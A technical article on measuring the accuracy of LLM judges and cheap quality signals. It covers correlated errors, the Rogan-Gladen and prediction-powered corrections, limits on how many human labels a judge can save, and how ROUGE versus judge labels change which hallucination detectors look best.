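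Medical statisticians use latent class analysis to estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests, including the reference, from their results on the same patients. The method treats each patient's true condition as unknown and estimates the error rates that best explain the observed combinations of results. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, tested the method on simulated data for five tests, one of which resembled culture. Treating that test as perfect understated the specificity of the other four by 10 to 20 percentage points, and the 95% intervals never contained the true value.

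Latent class models that assumed independent errors did better, but they still performed poorly in some cases. When the other four tests shared errors on infected patients, the interval for the specificity of the culture-like test contained the true value in only 8.3% of simulations. Models that allowed for this dependence raised this to about 97%. Simpler corrections that use known error rates of the reference have the same weakness. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reports that every correction it tested performed poorly when the new test and the reference had dependent errors.

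### Training on the judge's labels

Training the cheap signal on the judge's labels is the most direct way to make it share the judge's errors. The signal can learn the judge's systematic mistakes, such as passing confident wrong answers, but not necessarily its random ones, which have no pattern to learn.

A developer can check for this by having a judge from another family label the same training texts and training a second classifier on those labels. If each classifier agrees more with the judge that labeled its training data than with the other judge, it has probably learned something peculiar to that judge. For 10,000 documents of the length priced earlier, the second set of labels costs between $3 and $240.

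Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often LLM judges repeat the mistakes of a cheap classifier, Jev. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven test sets with graded human ratings and checked how three judges had rated the same items. The judges gave the same wrong rating as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). Some repetition is expected even if errors are independent, because all of these judges tend to rate lower than people do. To estimate how much, the researchers checked how often each judge gave that wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and human rating. This gave an expected rate of 50.3%.

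The result was similar for Perplexity's Decider, an open-weight classifier that also returns probabilities instead of text. The judges repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. The Decider's published training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label artificial examples, and one of the three judges was GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same series. That may explain part of the overlap. Jev's maker doesn't disclose its training data, so the cause of Jev's overlap with the judges is unknown.

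The 96.0% figure somewhat overstates the problem. On the test sets with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable opinions. Across all of Jev's errors, repetition exceeded the expected rate by 19 to 34 points on six test sets and by 9 on the seventh. But repetition was highest where Jev was most confident, and developers are most likely to accept those verdicts without checking.

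### A common base model

The judge and the signal may also come from the same model family, for example when a developer builds a reward model from a small Llama and uses a large one as the judge. With uncertainty scores, the same model may both compute the score and judge the answers, which Santilli and colleagues warn could inflate the result.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard of 71 models with four-option questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with the 33% expected if they picked at random among the three wrong options. Similarities between the models don't explain all of the excess, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, sharing a developer was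 associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with about 8.

The researchers then used the most accurate model from each developer as an answer key for the others. Each key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own errors. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

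Repeating the comparison with a judge from another model family can reveal this kind of overlap. Suppose the new judge has the same sensitivity and specificity as the old one, but makes errors unrelated to either classifier's. B's agreement would fall from 90% to 69.2%, and A's would stay at 69.2%. A less accurate judge would lower both figures, so the developer should check whether one signal's agreement falls more than the other's.

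A large drop is good evidence that the signal shared errors with the first judge, but the lack of a drop is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because the new judge may share those errors too. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a chance-corrected measure of overlapping mistakes. Published information about how models are related doesn't fully predict which ones share errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

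Switching to a stronger judge from the same company is unlikely to help. When Rao and Callison-Burch replaced their three judges with more expensive models from the same vendors, those models still repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident errors.

### A common surface cue

An unrelated judge and signal can still make overlapping errors if both respond to the same feature of the text. Length is the best-documented example. Santilli and colleagues found that answer length alone looked like a competitive signal when the labels came from word-overlap metrics, which themselves depend on length.

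An LLM judge with a length bias could have the same effect. Suppose half of the 1,000 answers are long and half are short, and each half has 300 good and 200 bad answers, so length carries no information about quality. The judge passes 300 good and 100 bad long answers, but only 240 good and 20 bad short ones. In total it still passes 540 good answers and 120 bad ones, so its overall sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

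A signal that passes every long answer and fails every short one has a true AUROC of 0.5. It agrees with 400 of this judge's 660 passes and 240 of the 340 fails, which gives an observed AUROC of 0.66. Classifier A, with a true AUROC of 0.80, has an observed AUROC of only 0.69.

The developer can expose the useless signal by sorting the answers into bands of similar length and computing the AUROC within each band. Here, the signal gives every answer in a band the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 in both bands. A signal that detects quality would keep most of its advantage. Some loss is normal because longer answers are sometimes better, and a good signal may correctly reflect that.

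Another method is to remove from the signal's scores whatever length can predict and then recompute the AUROC. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) applies this to length itself as a check, and the AUROC drops to exactly 0.5, as it should. For questions with fixed answer options, the same paper avoids a length-biased grader by checking for an exact match with the right option. However, the matching program marks an answer wrong if it can't extract the option the model chose, and if that happens more often with long answers, length affects the labels again.

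Both methods work only for a cue the developer has thought of. Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary or writing style could play the same role when a model states its confidence in words and another model judges the answer. Such cues are harder than length to measure and hold constant.

### Common training text and hard items

Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so they can learn the same misconceptions. To test for this, a developer can write questions that have a popular wrong answer and pair each popular answer with an equally bad one that rarely appears. If both the judge and the signal pass the popular answers much more often than the rare ones, familiarity is probably misleading both. Their training data may also have included a public benchmark's questions or labels. A developer can check whether their agreement depends on this exposure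 by comparing how often they agree on the benchmark and on new questions written after both were trained.

Some items are hard for every test. Keddie and colleagues note that severe infections are easier to detect by any method, so different tests tend to miss the same mild cases. Likewise, a judge and a probe with no training data in common may both miss a subtle gap in a proof. The developer can compare the judge and probe separately on crude and subtle errors, for instance by planting errors of each kind in answers known to be correct. If their tendency to miss the same errors largely disappears within each group, difficulty explains most of it.

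### Measuring the overlap directly

The pattern of results across several tests can reveal shared errors without a perfect reference. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, analysed 623 stool samples with five tests for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning. Three were immunological tests, which detect the bacterium's proteins. A model with independent errors predicted that 34.2 samples would be positive on all five tests, but 41 were. A model that allowed shared errors among the three immunological tests predicted 40.2 and fitted the whole dataset best, although it left some correlation between two pairs of tests unexplained.

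A developer could do the same with the verdicts of several judges and cheap signals. But the method infers the truth from how the tests agree, so it needs some tests whose errors are unrelated. If every judge passes the same kind of bad answer, the model may classify those answers as good. The panel of nine judges described earlier made enough unanimous mistakes to suggest this is a real danger.

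Human labels avoid that problem. The developer has people label a random sample, separates the good answers from the bad, and counts the errors that the judge and each classifier share within each group. In the example, the judge passes 30% of the 400 bad answers and each classifier passes 20%. If their errors were independent, the judge and a classifier would both pass 6%, or 24 answers. The judge and A do both pass 24, but the judge and B both pass 80, or 20%. In a sample with 100 bad answers, the expected counts would be 6 for A and 20 for B, a difference large enough to detect in most samples.

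## Checking and correcting the judge with human labels

The human labels that reveal shared errors can also correct for them. CaLLM, described earlier, uses such labels to adjust the judge's confidence in each verdict. Simpler corrections adjust only an aggregate of the verdicts, such as a pass rate.

### Correcting a pass rate

In the 1,000-answer example, the judge passes 66% of the answers although only 60% are good. A developer who knows the judge's error rates can recover the true figure with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

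true pass rate = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1),

where *p* is the judge's pass rate, *q*₁ its sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity. Here that is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60. With a specificity of 0.7, the judge would pass 30% of the answers even if all of them were bad. The numerator is the part of the pass rate above that floor, and dividing by Youden's J undoes the shrinkage described earlier.

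Without correction, this judge overstates pass rates below 75% and understates those above 75%, so a model that is right 90% of the time would appear to be right only 84% of the time.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, corrects the judge's pass rate without using its error rates. People label a random sample of the answers. For each one, the developer subtracts the judge's label from the human label, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and then averages the differences. In a typical sample of 200, the judge passes 24 bad answers and fails 12 good ones, so the average difference is (12 − 24) / 200 = −0.06. Adding this to the judge's overall pass rate of 0.66 gives a corrected rate of 0.60.

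Rogan-Gladen works even if the share of good answers differs between the calibration set and the answers being scored, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both. PPI requires the average difference between the judge's labels and the human labels to be the same on both, so the calibration set should be a random sample of the answers being scored. Suppose a team reuses its old calibration set for a weaker model that is right only 30% of the time, and the judge passes 48% of that model's answers. Rogan-Gladen correctly gives 30%, but PPI subtracts the 6-point difference measured on the old set and gives 42%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested this in a simulation where 50% of the scored answers were good and the share in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators compared, only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased.

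### How many human labels a correction needs

Judge labels are cheap, so the number of human labels usually limits the precision of a corrected pass rate. PPI++ is a version of PPI that makes better use of them:

true pass rate = human pass rate on the calibration set + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the calibration set).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The developer estimates the λ that minimizes the variance, which is about 0.64 in the example. The table applies the standard variance formulas to the example, assuming a random calibration set and unlimited judge labels.

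| Method | 95% interval with 200 human labels | Human labels needed for an interval 10 points wide |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points | 370 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8.6 points | 590 |
| PPI | ±5.8 points | 270 |
| PPI++ | ±5.3 points | 230 |

Rogan-Gladen does worse here than ignoring the judge, partly because dividing by J magnifies the uncertainty in the estimated error rates. The formula also doesn't use the share of good answers in the calibration set. It therefore works even when that share differs from the share in the data being evaluated, but it wastes information when the calibration set is a random sample of that data.

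*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the conditions under which Rogan-Gladen beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are good. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the conditions, although GPT-4.1-mini met them on the easier AlpacaEval.

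The same paper gives about 200 human labels as enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, for a judge with the example's error rates. That figure assumes the judge passes 30% of answers, which is the rate expected from this judge if every answer were bad, so the lower end of the interval is zero. A developer can reduce the number somewhat by choosing how many good and bad answers to include in the calibration set. The paper suggests starting with about ten of each, estimating the judge's error rates, and then collecting more of the kind that contributes more uncertainty.

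Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large random samples unless the judge is perfect. They also showed that a well-tuned PPI++ reaches the lowest possible variance for pass/fail labels. Their simulations each used 2,000 items and 20, 100 or 200 human labels. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. With only 20 human labels, Rogan-Gladen's estimates were also noticeably biased.

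The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges to compare Claude Opus 4 with three other models on Chatbot Arena votes. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, of which a random 10% were used for calibration. The average 90% interval for Claude's win rate was 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI, and a nearly useless 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen. The 41 to 49 human calibration votes alone would give a narrower interval, about 0.23 to 0.26 wide by the usual formula. The judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46, so their verdicts could add little information.

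Leaving the judge uncorrected is worse. In several of these comparisons, the interval computed from raw verdicts missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

### Correcting the score of a cheap signal

If a cheap signal's errors are independent of the judge's, its true sensitivity is

[P(signal and judge pass) − (1 − *q*₀) × P(signal passes)] / (true pass rate × J).

The subtraction removes the bad answers that both pass by coincidence. It also removes some good answers, and dividing by J makes up for those.

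Classifiers A and B from the earlier example, each with a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, show how much the formula depends on independence. Each passes 56% of all answers. Of all answers, 45.6% pass both A and the judge, so the formula gives A a sensitivity of (0.456 − 0.3 × 0.56) / (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.80, which is correct. B passes only answers that the judge passed, so 56% pass both B and the judge. The formula then gives B a sensitivity of (0.56 − 0.168) / 0.36 = 1.09, which is impossible. The matching formula for specificity, which swaps passes and fails, gives 0.80 for A and 1.23 for B.

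An impossible value is a useful warning, but shared errors often don't produce one. A third classifier also has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, but it passes 40 of the 120 bad answers the judge passed (A passes 24) and fails 24 of the 60 good answers the judge failed (A fails 12). The formulas give it a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.92, which look reasonable but are too high.

Medical researchers have used an equivalent formula for decades. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* applies it to a cell test for precancerous anal lesions in 261 patients, with biopsy as the reference. The correction raises the cell test's estimated sensitivity from 0.65 to 0.89. If the cell test and the biopsy tend to miss the same lesions, 0.89 is too high. In the paper's simulations, the formula could give impossible values even when errors were independent,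 if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the condition. So a developer who gets a sensitivity of 1.09 from a test set with very few good answers can't be sure that shared errors are the cause.

PPI works for both classifiers because it makes no assumption about how their errors relate to the judge's. The developer measures the signal's agreement with the judge on all the answers, then has people label a random subset. On that subset, the developer calculates the signal's agreement with the human labels minus its agreement with the judge, and adds the difference to the agreement measured on all the answers.

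| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the judge, all answers | 69.2% | 90.0% |
| Agreement with people minus agreement with the judge, labelled subset | +10.8 points | −10.0 points |
| Corrected accuracy | 80.0% | 80.0% |

These are averages over many random subsets, and the estimate from a single subset of 200 will be off by a few points. Ordinary PPI has a standard error of 2.9 points for either classifier, slightly worse than the 2.8 points from the 200 human labels alone. With PPI++, the estimate from 200 human labels is as precise as one from about 290 human labels alone for A, but only 225 for B. The judge helps less with B because the two are so often wrong on the same examples.

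### Reusing one calibration for two models

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the judge's error rates, so a team might measure them on one model's answers and reuse them for every later model. This would save many human labels, but it fails if the judge is less accurate on a later model's answers. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time. The judge has its usual sensitivity of 0.9 on the first model's answers but only 0.8 on the second's, perhaps because its explanations are written in an unfamiliar style. The judge passes 60% of the second model's answers, which the first model's calibration converts to (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50%, 10 points below the corrected score of the equally good first model.

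In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found much larger distortions on real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered MMLU-Pro questions, and a judge read their reasoning, with the final answer removed, to decide whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key provided the true labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

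On the biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and 75% of Gemma's. Some of its apparent errors may be rejections of correct answers with faulty reasoning, because the answer key checks only the final choice. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

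| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's calibration for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

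Gemma was better at biology, but the judge rejected so many of its correct answers that the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. With a shared calibration, Rogan-Gladen divides this gap by J, which was 0.38, so the corrected estimate put Gemma about 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. PPI++ used no more human labels in total than the shared calibration and correctly put Gemma ahead, but it exaggerated the lead.

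One of the two checks Fiedler recommends before trusting a corrected comparison is to measure J separately for each model, because a low J makes corrected scores unstable. On law questions, Mistral Large's J as a judge was 0.14 for Gemma and 0.18 for Qwen. It passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. Because both pass rates were too high by about 39 points, the raw difference between the models was, by chance, almost exactly right, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of a good judge.

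The other check is the difference in J between the models, with its confidence interval. For biology, the difference was 0.29 and the interval excluded zero, so sharing a calibration was unsafe. Sharing can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. In mathematics, the difference was 0.12 and the interval just included zero, yet the shared calibration put Gemma significantly behind when the models were practically equal. The check also removes much of the saving from sharing a calibration, because measuring J requires human labels for each model.

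A developer can adapt this check to a learned signal by computing the judge's J separately on the answers the signal passes and those it fails. The corrected-sensitivity formula requires J to be the same in both groups. For classifier A, J is 0.6 in both. For classifier B, it is 0 among the answers B passes and 0.375 among those it fails, so the formula doesn't apply to B.

### Why correction saves at most half the labels at the frontier

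PPI++ needs 230 human labels in the example where human labels alone would need 370. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how large such savings can get. If ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels, even the best unbiased correction makes each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. In the example ρ² is 0.385, so each label is worth about 1.6.

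They then proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model. In that case, correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many judge labels the developer uses.

If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes every answer has 90% agreement with the truth but is useless for correction. Another judge with 90% agreement might fail all 100 bad answers among 1,000 and also fail 100 good ones. In that case ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. This is the best a judge with 90% agreement can do for this model, so each label is always worth less than two.

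The proof makes several assumptions:

- The human and judge labels are both pass or fail. For graded judge scores, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit, but only for PPI++ and not for every possible correction.
- The developer picks the items for human labelling at random.
- The correction treats the judge as a black box and doesn't model which questions are hard.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, so that the judge's agreement can be compared with the model's accuracy.

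The last assumption matters most in practice. A judge may be far more accurate than the model it evaluates if it has a reference answer, or if it only has to check whether a reply contains a storage time. Dorner and colleagues also give a more general limit for such cases. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each human label can be worth up to four labels used without the judge. If it makes a tenth as many, each can be worth up to twenty.

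They tested the limit with leading models of 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, they used the judge's own answers in place of the answer key. A human label combined with the judge was worth more than two labels without it only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B, and many of the other MMLU values were well below two. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the value stayed below two for all six models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its chosen answers helped a little. With probabilities from Llama-3.1-405B, a label was worth slightly more than two for Llama-3-70B, which was about 5 points less accurate than the judge.

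A company evaluating its newest model often has no better model to act as the judge. Unless checking the answers is much easier than writing them, the company should plan to collect at least half as many human labels as it would need without a judge. A judge can save more labels when the model being evaluated is older or smaller.

The limit also applies to learned signals such as pass/fail classifiers, because they too are models that answer yes or no. Once a signal is as accurate as the judge, using the judge can save at most half of the human labels needed to measure the signal's accuracy. Classifiers A and B are both 80% accurate, just below the judge's 82%, and using the judge made each human label worth only 1.4 labels for A and 1.1 for B.

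### When people disagree about the right label

All of these corrections treat the human label as correct, but some items have more than one reasonable label. Whether a sarcastic comment is toxic can depend on who reads it, and a single reader may find both answers defensible. Raters usually have to choose one answer anyway.

Suppose 30 of 100 raters think a comment can only be called toxic, 30 think it can only be called harmless, and 40 would accept either label. If those 40 all choose "harmless" when forced to pick one, 30% of the raters call the comment toxic. Now suppose an LLM judge's runs split in the same proportions, but the judge outputs "toxic" whenever either label is acceptable. It would call the comment toxic in 70% of its runs, so its majority label would be the opposite of the raters', even though both treat the same labels as acceptable at the same rates. A judge can also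 match the raters' forced choices while differing from them on which labels are acceptable.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects the choice of a judge, comparing nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, such as the fluency and factual consistency of summaries. Judges chosen because they best matched people's single answers performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen with the paper's method, which compares all the answers that people and judges mark as reasonable. In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), the difference was 34% for toxicity ratings with five judges.

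The researchers could ask the judges for every reasonable answer, but the existing datasets contained only one answer per human rater. They therefore simulated how often people would have accepted another answer, using the wide range they had measured in the judges. For the fluency of summaries, judges that chose the negative answer had between a 10% and a 53% chance of also accepting the positive one. The losses are real if people vary as much as the judges do, which the study couldn't test.

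Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing the ambiguity where possible, for example with a clearly defined "maybe" option, and otherwise asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. A team that already has single answers can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample to estimate how raters choose when in doubt. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as having the full information. If a team can't collect paired ratings, comparing the full spread of human answers with the judge's usually works better than comparing majority labels. The method covers only scales with a fixed set of options and assumes all raters resolve their doubts the same way.

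When people disagree, PPI can still be useful if the developer defines the target quality as the share of people who would pass an answer. A label from one randomly chosen rater per item is then enough, because the ratings average out to that share. But PPI can't show whether people who failed an answer would also have accepted a pass.

### Damaged texts instead of human labels

Another approach is to create texts whose quality is known in advance. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, had language models rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication. A good quality score should fall as the damage increases, so they used the rank correlation between the score and the damage level in place of the score's correlation with human ratings.

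They tried this on seven text metrics, including BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, in various configurations. For each dataset, they ranked the metrics by how well each tracked the damage, ranked them again by how well each tracked human ratings, and then correlated the two rankings.

| Task | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Questions in Czech and Slovak | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| English reading comprehension | 0.21 to 0.87 |
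| Translation from English to Czech | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Translation from Czech to Ukrainian | 0.79 to 0.95 |

The ranges cover three models that produced the damage, each prompted with and without examples. For summaries, the correlation was 0.83 in one configuration and 0.04 in another, so the choice of model can determine whether the method works. Changing the wording of the prompt mattered much less. The high values for Ukrainian are partly an accident, because ROUGE's standard software discards Cyrillic letters, which made some metrics so bad that any method would have ranked them last.

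The values for English to Czech may be low because the translation systems for that pair are all good, and a metric that can detect invented facts may not be able to distinguish two good translations. Landesberg's deliberately bad fifth answers made GPT-5 look better because large differences in quality are easier to detect.

Damaged texts can only show that a signal misses the kinds of error someone thought to include. The labels also record the damage the model was asked to do, which may differ from the damage it did, especially in languages it handles poorly. If that model is related to the signal or judge being tested, its errors may be unusually easy or hard for that signal or judge to detect. Eigler and colleagues accept that a new task or language may still need a small set of human labels to check whether the method can be trusted there.

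## Testing detectors of wrong answers against a judge

Question answering is convenient for testing detectors of wrong answers because many datasets supply a reference answer to every question. A model answers the questions, a detector scores how likely each answer is to be wrong, and a label records whether it was wrong. AUROC then measures how well the scores separate wrong answers from right ones. Many studies took the label from ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. Researchers who compared ROUGE with an LLM judge found that the choice of label changed which detectors looked best.

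The judge's task here is fairly easy because it only has to decide whether the model's answer means the same as the reference answer. The gaps in knowledge that hurt GPT-4o's performance on the finance questions therefore matter much less.

### The signals

Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, and a low value suggests an error. Perplexity uses the average per token instead, which removes the direct effect of length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the sequence probability is 0.73 for a 3-token answer and 0.12 for a 20-token answer, but the perplexity is 1/0.9, or 1.11, for both.

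Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, and Eigenscore measures similar variation in the model's internal states. Probes, unlike the other signals, must be trained on labelled examples. Detectors also differ in speed, so *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, separately analyses how long each one takes to prepare its inputs, train and run.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scores for a particular answer from scores for a question. Semantic entropy is a score for the question, since it doesn't depend on which of the sampled answers the user sees. An uncertainty score can catch only errors that the model is unsure about, so it may miss a false fact that the model has learned and repeats confidently every time.

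### How ROUGE mislabels answers

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Precision divides the length of that sequence by the length of the answer, recall divides it by the length of the reference, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Researchers usually count an answer as right if F1 reaches a threshold such as 0.3.

In an example from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied with a 12-word sentence that ended in the right year. The reference was just "1813", so recall is 1, precision is 1/12 and F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, and ROUGE labels the answer wrong. With a one-word reference, a right answer of *n* words can score at most 2/(*n* + 1), so every right answer longer than five words fails. The wrong answer "23 episodes" passes with a score of 0.5 when the reference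 is "24 episodes".

When references are this short, the ROUGE label depends heavily on answer length, so any signal that correlates with length will seem to detect errors.

### Testing the same detectors with both labels

*The Illusion of Progress* measured how much the choice of label matters. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, marked each answer correct, incorrect or a refusal, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong. The models' measured accuracy depended heavily on whether ROUGE or the judge labelled the answers. On NQ-Open, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% with ROUGE and 39.0% with the judge.

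Three people checked each of 200 Mistral answers to see whether the judge or ROUGE labeled them better. Agreement with people was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE. These numbers match Cohen's kappa, and the counts behind them can be worked out from the paper's precision and recall.

| | Judge | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers failed, of 70 | 67 | 67 |
| Right answers failed, of 130 | 24 | 100 |
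| Raw agreement with people | 86.5% | 48.5% |

The ROUGE and judge labels both caught nearly all the wrong answers, but ROUGE also rejected most of the right ones. (One passage in the paper calls ROUGE's precision high, but the paper's table gives 0.401, or 67 of 167.) The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. At least one of the two is wrong on each of these answers, so both probably do better on ordinary answers. The sample is good evidence that the judge is the better label, but not of how often either errs in normal use.

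The next table gives AUROCs for Mistral's answers, averaged over the three datasets.

| Signal | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 |

With ROUGE labels, counting the length of the answer beat every detector in the study. With judge labels, semantic entropy came first.

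Among published detectors, perplexity on NQ-Open fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower value. Measured from the starting value, the drop is 31%. Chance is 0.5, so perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing, which may be a more informative measure.

Independent, random errors by the judge pull an AUROC towards 0.5, but they can't explain a fall to 0.584. On the 200 checked answers, 97% of the judge's passes and 74% of its fails were right. A judge that accurate would lower a true AUROC of 0.852 to about 0.75.

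None of the paper's AUROCs is below 0.5, even for signals close to chance, so the researchers may have reversed any signal that pointed the wrong way. Mistral's perplexity was lower for longer answers (a correlation of −0.42), and ROUGE tends to mark longer answers wrong. The 0.852 may therefore come from a reversed signal, with lower perplexity predicting a wrong answer.

Some signals score lower with ROUGE labels than with judge labels. For Llama on TriviaQA, perplexity scored 0.733 with ROUGE labels and 0.789 with judge labels, and semantic entropy scored 0.769 and 0.832. The gap between the two also depends on the format of the answers. When the prompt contained five examples of short answers, the gap for Llama's Eigenscore nearly closed, from 0.763 with ROUGE labels and 0.686 with judge labels to 0.761 and 0.746. The gap for Mistral's perplexity stayed large, at 0.777 with ROUGE labels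 and 0.635 with judge labels.

Much of the damage comes from turning the ROUGE score into a pass or fail at a fixed threshold. The graded score separated answers the judge passed from those it failed with an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral, even without examples in the prompt.

Length also carries some real information, because wrong answers tended to be longer. With examples in the prompt and judge labels, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, ahead of Eigenscore (0.694) and just behind semantic entropy (0.732). A new detector that can't beat answer length isn't worth the extra computation.

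### When signal and label both depend on length

Santilli and colleagues explain why a biased label changes the ranking of the signals instead of just adding noise. Sequence probability falls with every extra token. When the reference is short, the ROUGE F1 score of a correct answer also falls as the answer gets longer. If ROUGE wrongly labels a long correct answer as an error, the answer's sequence probability is likely to be low too, and the test counts this as a successful detection. Perplexity does not benefit in this way, so sequence probability can rank above perplexity even if it is no better at finding errors.

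The test covered 8 signals, 7 correctness labels, 4 datasets and 4 models of about 7 billion parameters. The ranking of the signals changed with the label, and sequence probability, perplexity and probes moved the most. The length-only baselines looked competitive under word-overlap labels but came last under labels from a judge.

Four people then checked each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B against the reference, ignoring their own knowledge. The labels that agreed best with theirs came from Qwen2.5-72B, prompted as a judge, and AlignScore, a much smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another. ROUGE-L recall came next, when an answer had to contain every word of the reference in order. Recall doesn't depend on the length of the answer, but a model could exploit it by listing several answers, including the right one.

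Labels from the judge and AlignScore were the least biased by length because both compare meanings, so extra words don't count against a right answer. On answers where all four people agreed, both separated right from wrong at every length. The evidence that judges prefer padded answers comes from judges choosing the better of two texts, which depends more on taste than a yes/no question about whether an answer matches a reference.

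The two studies still differ on how useful answer length is for detecting wrong answers when a judge decides which are wrong, perhaps because of their prompts. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which probably made the answers more similar in length. *The Illusion of Progress* used a prompt for the briefest possible answer, but the models often didn't follow this instruction.

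Santilli and colleagues recommend judges, though they warn about using one model as both judge and signal. They expect the effect of this overlap to be limited because judges make few errors on this task. They also advise checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task or dataset. Their own experiments include a case that calls for this caution, in which a probe is trained on a judge's labels and then tested on labels from the same judge.

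### Choosing a label that favours a method

If the ranking depends on the label, a researcher can pick the label that makes a new method look good. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. For each of 14 signals, they searched for the correctness metric and settings that most improved its rank. The table gives the share of tests in which a signal ranked in the top three.

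| Signal | Average over judges | Most favourable label |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Sequence probability | 37.5% | 68.8% |
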